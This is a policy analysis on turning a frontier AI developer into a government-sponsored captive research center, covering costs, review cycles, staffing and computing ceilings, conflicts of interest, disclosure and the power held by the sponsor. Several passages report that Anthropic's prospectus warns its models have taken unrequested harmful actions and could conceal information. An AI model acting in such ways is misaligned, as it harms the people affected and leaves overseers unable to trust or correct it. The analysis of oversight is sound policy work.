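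From January 2027 the Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will be four short of the 60 senators that most bills need to get past a filibuster, and their majority in either chamber will be too small to override a veto alone. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects pressure for rules on frontier models but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. The bills these sources describe would regulate private developers but leave them privately owned.

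### Converting an existing company

None of the first four routes lets the government turn a company into a center against its will, because both must agree to a sponsoring agreement. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. If Congress authorized it, the government could take a company, but the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay just compensation, normally the market value.

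**Shareholders.** Paying shareholders market value for a frontier AI company would be very expensive. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article that relies on press reports, says that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. At that price, buying Anthropic would cost about 63 times what all the centers together spent on R&D in fiscal year 2025.

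If the whole company became a center and shareholders kept their shares, the shares would lose nearly all of that value. The article says Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, or about $52 billion a year. If the government reimbursed that spending and added a 4% fee, roughly what Aerospace and MITRE received in the early 1990s, the company would earn about $2 billion a year. Investors would not pay $2 trillion for that, so the whole company probably would not convert voluntarily unless the government bought the shares or the company was failing.

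About 80% of the commitments reportedly cannot be canceled, so after the conversion the government, a buyer or the remaining shareholders would still owe more than $400 billion, whatever the center decided to build.

A developer could more plausibly put only part of itself under a sponsor, placing its most advanced research in the center and keeping its other business, which the competition ban would not cover. Its shareholders would still own the parent company. The Energy Department's laboratories are a precedent for a company running a center, though the government usually owns those sites.

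Model weights that a company trained with its own money belong to the company until it sells or licenses them. The FAR's requirement on capital assets does not mention models, so the parties would have to settle who owns the existing weights, the models trained later at public expense and the training methods behind both. If they copied the usual Genesis terms, the operator would keep its inventions and the government could only use them. An operator that left might then take with it the right to develop the model further.

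Model weights are harder to control than a laboratory building because they can be copied. A parent that handed its weights to the center could keep a copy, and its engineers would remember how they trained the model. A sponsor that wanted real control would need the agreement to require the parent to delete its copies or to limit what the parent could do with them.

**Customers.** A defense center may not do commercial work, so businesses that used the company's models would have to find another supplier. An Energy Department laboratory may work for companies, but not in direct competition with domestic firms. Because several American developers sell similar models, a laboratory probably could not sell ordinary subscriptions unless a statute allowed it.

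The company could instead transfer its customers to a separate firm, as MITRE transferred its outside work to Mitretek in 1996. The new firm could sell the models that existed at the split, but it would fall behind its competitors within months without the center's later models. If the center licensed each new model to the firm, customers would continue to get good service, but the sponsor would have to decide before every release whether the model was safe to sell.

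## How each control would work at a frontier AI developer

Suppose the government has used one of these routes, and a captive center is now training frontier models under a sponsoring agreement. No such center exists, so how the controls would work there can only be inferred from the rules and from their record elsewhere. The most detailed figures for comparison come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had to publish its accounts when it applied in autumn 2026 to sell shares to the public. Anthropic is only one developer, and its figures on how much of its work AI does are self-reported.

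### What the center would cost

The 41 existing centers together spent $31.8 billion on R&D in fiscal year 2025. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic's November 10 filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year ending September 30, 2027. Anthropic gets much of its computing through leases and cloud contracts, so these commitments are the closest thing it has to a capital budget. The $900.9 billion total exceeds the $518 billion that the press reported earlier, partly because it runs to 2045 and not just for the next decade.

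A center without customers would need less money. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion to serve paying customers. The other $6.5 billion presumably paid for training, research and the company's own use of its models. At an annual rate, that is $13 billion, almost three times what Sandia, the largest center, spends in a year.

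| Item | Amount | Multiple of all centers' R&D in fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia's R&D, fiscal year 2025 | $4.7 billion | 0.15 |
| Anthropic's computing not used to serve customers, first half of 2026, doubled | $13 billion | 0.4 |
| Anthropic's revenue, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | 1.0 |
| Anthropic's commitments due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | 2.2 |
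| All Anthropic's commitments, to 2045 | $900.9 billion | 28 |

The $13 billion is probably already too low. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. If that total covers the same costs as Grandhi's figure, Anthropic spent more on computing in the third quarter than in the first half.

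A center funded by yearly appropriations would also struggle to commit to computing purchases far enough ahead, unless Congress gave it multi-year funding. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says Anthropic usually books most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its capacity, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices.

### A five-year agreement for models that last six months

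The sponsoring agreement and the comprehensive review are meant to keep a center from straying from its purpose or continuing after it is no longer needed. An AI center could do both, but the more urgent danger is a single bad decision between reviews, such as training or releasing a model that its developers cannot control.

Grandhi reports that models less than six months old earned more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter. At that pace, a center would produce about ten generations of models under one five-year agreement. A review in the fourth year would mostly assess models that the center had already replaced.

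Five years is the maximum, so a sponsor could sign for one year at a time. But short agreements would work against the long relationship that *FAR Overhaul* encourages as a way to attract good staff. Suppliers would also be wary of signing long leases with an organization that might lose its sponsor in a year.

The Defense Department's project-by-project approvals would fit better than the review. If the agreement defined every large training run and every release as a separate project, the center would have to show its plans and safeguards each time. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar for private developers, a pause of 60 to 90 days before they may use a new model to build the next one. A 90-day pause would take up about half of a six-month cycle, so a sponsor that needed longer to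 decide would effectively set the pace of development. Some people would want that, but it should be a deliberate choice and not the result of a backlog.

At the founding and at each renewal, the sponsor would have to show that no alternative source could meet its need. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still selling models as good as the center's, the sponsor would struggle to show this unless it defined the need differently, for example as models trained on secret data or developed without pressure from investors. If the government instead closed or absorbed the private developers, no alternatives would remain, and the center would pass the test at every renewal.

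### Whether the sponsor could judge the work

The FAR's requirement for government expertise matters more than usual in frontier AI, because the developers don't fully understand their own products. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the first of the prospectus's 88 risk factors is that Anthropic's models have behaved in unintended ways and may do so again, including by taking harmful actions that nobody asked for.

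A sponsor would need people who could read a training plan and see what might go wrong. Developers want to hire the same people, and the sponsor would have to pay them civil-service salaries. Even the proposal to enlarge CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would give it at most 150 technical staff, equal to about 3% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. An overseer needs fewer people than a developer because it checks only selected decisions, but 150 people could easily spend all their time on one model while the center trained the next.

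The Federation of American Scientists recommends close ties and staff exchanges between CAISI and the testing center it wants to create. It also passes on advice from an expert panel at the Institute for Defense Analyses that the best sponsors set research objectives and let the laboratory choose its methods. That advice suits a testing laboratory but probably not a developer, because much of the danger in frontier AI depends on how the work is done, including what a model can reach while it trains, how much its developers rely on it to check its own work, and who can copy the weights. A sponsor that supervised only objectives would miss these dangers. To supervise methods, it would have to work much as the Energy Department does at laboratories that handle plutonium, and it might draw the same complaints about delay and micromanagement.

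A sponsor without enough experts could hire a second center to examine the first. The FAR requires expertise that is "available" to the government, but it is unclear whether a contractor's staff would count.

### The competition ban

The ban would serve a purpose at an AI center that helped agencies choose models or tested companies' models for security flaws, because the center would see those companies' secrets.

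This control would not remove the sales motive, which many critics of the developers consider the root of the problem, because it covers only federal contracts. The Defense and Energy Departments' own limits on commercial work would remove most of that motive.

The evidence that this motive matters is fairly good. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, read the filing in detail. He concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails, and that it will not slow down unless the others do. An article in Common Dreams argues that computing contracts that cannot be canceled, combined with quarterly forecasts for shareholders, would give Anthropic a strong incentive not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommended a pause. But the motive does not prevent every delay.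 According to Ya Libnan, Amodei has said that the company recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

Even without customers, the center could be in a race. If its mission were to acquire AGI, the goal that the U.S.-China commission proposed in 2024, its staff and sponsor would know that they could lose their funding if they fell behind China or a private rival.

The center would also lose the revenue that pays for computing. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of what all the centers spend on R&D in a year. Its operating loss for the quarter was only $567 million, and Hindustan Times notes that this was after a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Customers were therefore covering nearly all its running costs. Taxpayers would have to pay the research part of those costs, and fewer users would find faults in the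 models.

Two other rules could limit the use of the center's models even inside the government:

- *Work for other agencies.* The Department of Veterans Affairs could buy a capable model from several companies, so under the FAR's private-sector test it probably could not turn to a center in another department.
- *Production.* Training a model looks like development. Running thousands of copies for federal offices every day looks more like the quantity production that centers may not do without legislation, but the FAR's drafters were thinking of hardware and the text does not settle the question.

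### Conflicts of interest

The most obvious conflict of interest would be inside the center. If the same organization builds a model and decides whether it is safe, an honest finding that the model is unsafe delays its own work. The competition ban does not address this kind of impaired objectivity. The conflict-of-interest rules might not help much either, because they cover an organization's other interests, and a center judging its own model would have no other interest in the usual sense.

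The natural solution would be for one center to build models and another, with a different operator, to test them. The federation's proposed laboratory would suit the testing role, since it would study models that others had trained. The two centers would need to be separated as strictly as MITRE and Mitretek were in 1996.

A parent that sold AI commercially would create the other two kinds of conflict. Its center might help write federal safety standards that favored the parent's models, or see the results of security tests on a competitor's models. The sponsor would have to write limits on the parent into the agreement. These would be harder to enforce than MITRE's, because an engineer who moved back to the parent would bring knowledge of how to train a better model.

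Suppliers would also create conflicts of interest. Grandhi describes Amazon as Anthropic's investor, lender, cloud provider, marketplace, customer and competitor. A center would have fewer such ties because it would have no investors, but it would still need to buy computing from companies that build their own models. Those companies would learn how much computing it was buying and roughly when it was training. The government might also be comparing their models with the center's.

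Staff would have conflicts of interest too. A researcher who joined from a private developer might own shares or options worth millions of dollars in a company affected by nearly everything the center did. If the center strictly applied the Institute for Defense Analyses' $15,000 limit, it would have to make new staff sell their holdings or keep some of its best people off its most important work.

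### What the sponsor would learn

The duty to disclose could be the most valuable of the controls. Developers now keep their strongest models in-house for some time before release, and outsiders know only what the company chooses to publish about them. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. Experts said the attack would need an impractical amount of computing, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group, according to Ya Libnan. The article also cites Axios's reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

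A center's sponsor could ask to see an unreleased model's test results, or the record of an incident, without waiting for a law or relying on the company's goodwill. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the current gap in government access is alarming. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights and so has fuller access to American frontier models than the U.S. government does.

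People can disclose only what they recognize as needing disclosure, as Dennis Blair's case showed. Disclosure would be harder at an AI center, because its managers could report only what they knew about their models. According to Reuters, Anthropic's prospectus warned that the company's models could conceal information. The sponsor would need direct access to the models, and the agreement would have to specify that access.

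### The staff-year ceiling

The ceiling grows much more slowly than a frontier developer does. The ceiling for all ten defense centers together rose by about 5% between 2013 and 2021. Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express.

Suppose a new defense center had 2,000 technical staff, each working one staff year for the department. At the Software Engineering Institute's 2021 rate of about $412,000 per staff year, they would cost about $824 million, more than a quarter of the $2.9 billion that the 2026 act allows for all the centers. The ceiling would therefore restrict hiring unless Congress raised it or the existing centers gave up that much work.

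The staff-year ceiling would do much less to restrict what the center could accomplish. According to Mint, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. If the center's staff made the same gain, their 2,000 staff years would yield as much code as 90,000 staff years at the 2024 rate, about 15 times the entire ceiling for fiscal year 2021.

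This comparison exaggerates the change. More code is not always better code, and a company selling shares wants investors to see a large number. AI could also write 90% of the code without doing 90% of the research, since people may still choose the problems and judge the results. But the ceiling would fail even if the real gain were much smaller. If AI only doubled what each person could do, the center would produce 4,000 staff years of work while using 2,000.

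The dollar version of the limit has the same gap, since the department leaves capital equipment out of the spending it reports. A computer that the center bought would probably not count, and it is unclear whether rented computing or fees for using an AI agent would. A center that was short of staff years but free to buy computing would have a reason to hand more of its research to AI agents, which is the wrong incentive if the concern is losing control of AI.

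### A ceiling on computing

Congress could limit computing instead, since developers need large amounts of it and cannot easily hide that they are using it. The closest precedent is the yearly limit in the appropriations act. The main difficulty would be choosing the unit for measuring computing.

| Unit | Advantage | How the center could do more under the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Congress already limits the centers this way | Wait for prices to fall, or accept free or discounted computing |
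| Chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) | Auditors can check suppliers' records | Switch to faster chips |
| Operations (individual calculations) | The count is the same whatever the chip | Find training methods that need fewer operations |

For example, a limit of 500 million chip-hours a year would let the center run about 57,000 chips around the clock. If it replaced them with chips that were twice as fast, it could do twice as much computation within the limit. Congress could prevent this by limiting computing operations instead of chip-hours. But if researchers then found a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, the center could train two such models, or a better one. Any fixed ceiling would therefore loosen over time. Congress would have to lower it regularly to keep the same effect, but it has tended to leave the staff-year ceiling almost unchanged for years.

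The law would also need to avoid some gaps in the present limit, which covers only money from the defense act. Companies already give federal researchers free computing. Google, for example, promised the Genesis Mission $40 million in AI use and cloud credits in July 2026, according to Host. A ceiling on appropriated dollars would not count such gifts, or computing that another agency or the operator's parent paid for. A ceiling on operations could cover all the computing the center used, whoever paid.

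Testing also uses computing, so a center near its limit might cut testing before training. The existing act sets a smaller limit for study centers within the total. Here, Congress could instead set a minimum by reserving part of the total for testing. Congress would have to set the amounts early because developers book computing capacity more than a year ahead.

Enforcement would be easier than for staff time because an auditor could compare the center's reports with the records of a few suppliers. In an earlier version of Anthropic's filing, four suppliers (Broadcom, Google, Amazon and SpaceX's AI business) accounted for up to about $510 billion of roughly $895 billion in commitments, if the amounts do not overlap.

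Computing is only a proxy for what a model can do. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested limiting capability itself. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Such limits would track the danger more closely, but Congress could not write them into an appropriations act without a reliable test of intelligence, which the sponsor would need the center's help to devise.

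### Fees and researchers' pay

The kind of spending that led Congress to restrict fees would be trivial compared with an AI center's computing bill. More seriously, the fee could not cover the expenses operators legitimately need it for.

In fiscal year 1994, the Army funded MITRE's contract two months late. If that happened to a center that spent $13 billion a year on computing, its operator would have to borrow more than $2 billion and pay the interest itself. Because of the limits on new buildings, a defense center would also have to lease its data center or put it on a military base.

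People expect a center to do best on pay. If the federation's comparison with federal pay used the 2025 limit on ordinary civil-service salaries, about $195,000, then AI companies often pay new PhDs about $390,000 and senior researchers about $975,000. The government reimbursed contractors for at most $671,000 of an employee's pay that year. A center could therefore match the companies' pay for new PhDs, but to match it for senior researchers, its operator would have to cover about $300,000 a year for each one.

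The operator could cover that gap from its fee. The gap would be about $91 million for 300 senior researchers, and a 4% fee on $13 billion would be $520 million. The sponsor might also use the exception for specialists with scarce skills. Cash salaries are therefore not the main obstacle, as long as the sponsor accepts a large fee and Congress does not object.

Shares are a much bigger obstacle. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has 1.77 billion stock options outstanding, or about 334,000 for each current employee. The average holding would gain about $3.3 million for every $10 by which the share price exceeded the options' purchase price. The average is misleading, because former employees and others presumably hold some options and senior people have far more than junior ones. But a nonprofit center has no shares to offer, and the pay cap would prevent the government from reimbursing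 cash on that scale.

The federation answers that many researchers would accept less money in return for freedom, since some already leave industry for much lower university salaries so that they can publish and choose their own problems. This is a good argument for a testing center, but a center that built frontier models would probably have to keep its training methods and weights secret, so it could offer neither shares nor the freedom to publish. It would have to rely on a sense of public duty, access to large computers and perhaps relief from commercial pressure. These have attracted good scientists to the weapons laboratories, though those laboratories do not compete with private companies for people who design warheads.

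### The case for a captive center

Several people and organizations have made parts of the case for a captive center, though not for exactly this kind. The federation makes the argument about hiring, but for testing models, not building them. The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes furthest toward government ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. MITRE's proposed "Federal Frontier Labs" would be narrower than a general-purpose developer. They would be hubs where government and companies use federal data to pursue advances in particular fields.

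Together, these parts make a reasonable case for the model. A sponsor would hear about dangerous capabilities when the center's staff did, and it could stop a training run by refusing to approve the project, without any investor losing money. The staff would earn more than civil servants, so the government could direct work that it could not staff itself. The country has run this kind of arrangement for decades at Los Alamos, where a contractor's scientists do extremely dangerous work under government control.

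The developers' own statements help this case a little. In November 2026, Amodei said the government should have the power to block training or releases, because only a law could make every company comply. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". If the companies do not trust each other to stop, it makes some sense to put the work under an organization that can stop it. But both men want rules for private developers, not a transfer to the government. A law requiring embedded evaluators and approval of training runs could provide much of the disclosure that a center would, and the companies would still pay for their own computers.

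### The case against

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes any government control of AI on principle, while others object to particular effects. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. He was talking about regulation, but a captive center could also put smaller companies at a disadvantage if one of today's large developers ran it and received public money and secret data that they did not.

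The practical objections are about speed and money. A new center takes about 18 months to set up, and private developers might replace their models three times in that period. It would cost at least 40% of what the government now spends on R&D at all its centers, and Congress refused $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. An underfunded center might be worse than none, because it would fall behind private developers and control only second-rate models, while officials might believe they had dealt with the problem.

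A frontier AI center's size would also make budget cuts harder to absorb. Centers have coped with cuts by laying people off, as MITRE did in 2025, but one with long leases on data centers could not reduce its costs as easily. Even though the center would no longer have a sales motive, its sponsor might keep paying for a training run it doubted because the computers would otherwise sit idle.

Unless Congress closed private developers or limited what they could build, a center would also give the government control of only one developer and little influence over the rest. A government monopoly would solve that problem but raise critics' greatest concern.

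### Power in the hands of the sponsor

The agency that sponsors an ordinary center decides what it studies, funds it, reviews it and sees its confidential information. This causes little concern when the subject is air-traffic control. At a frontier developer, the same agency would decide what some of the most capable AI systems were for, which parts of the government could use them, whether they were safe, and how much the public would learn. The rules for centers would do little to answer the objection in Lawfare about concentrated power, because they are mostly protections for the sponsor against its center and contain almost nothing to protect anyone else from the sponsor.

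The sponsor would also be under political control, as the National Science Foundation was when the White House decided to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research. A president could order the sponsor to relax the limits on a captive AI center, since most come from regulations, agreements and department policy rather than statutes. A president could also use the center to restrain development, so the risk depends on who holds office.

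The courts offer limited protection, because an operator with an ordinary contract would have a weaker claim than the atmospheric center's operator had. An AI operator might also be reluctant to sue its only customer.

That leaves Congress, which could refuse to fund the center. This would give it more power over a center than it has over Anthropic, which held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But cutting off funding is a blunt way to correct a misuse, and a stopgap law would normally continue the funding. To change the center's rules over the president's veto, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Wiblin thinks a veto on AI would be very hard to override at today's levels of concern, but he suggests that Congress could avoid this problem by using bills that must pass each year. Congress has used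 that method on the defense centers since the 1990s, and Section 8026 is the result.

Private control is concentrated too. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board, while a company that the seven founders own would hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the documents as allowing the founders, together with employees, to overrule the trust. A federal sponsor at least answers to an elected president. But Anthropic must keep its customers and suppliers, and the government can investigate or regulate it from outside. If the government ran the center, its regulator and its sponsor would both work for the president.

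Congress could spread the power out by putting the center that builds models under one department and the center that tests them under another, requiring both to report directly to its committees, and giving GAO access to the test results. An AI center would also need an independent review panel much more than the defense centers did. Congress would have to write these protections into a statute, because a president could otherwise remove them.
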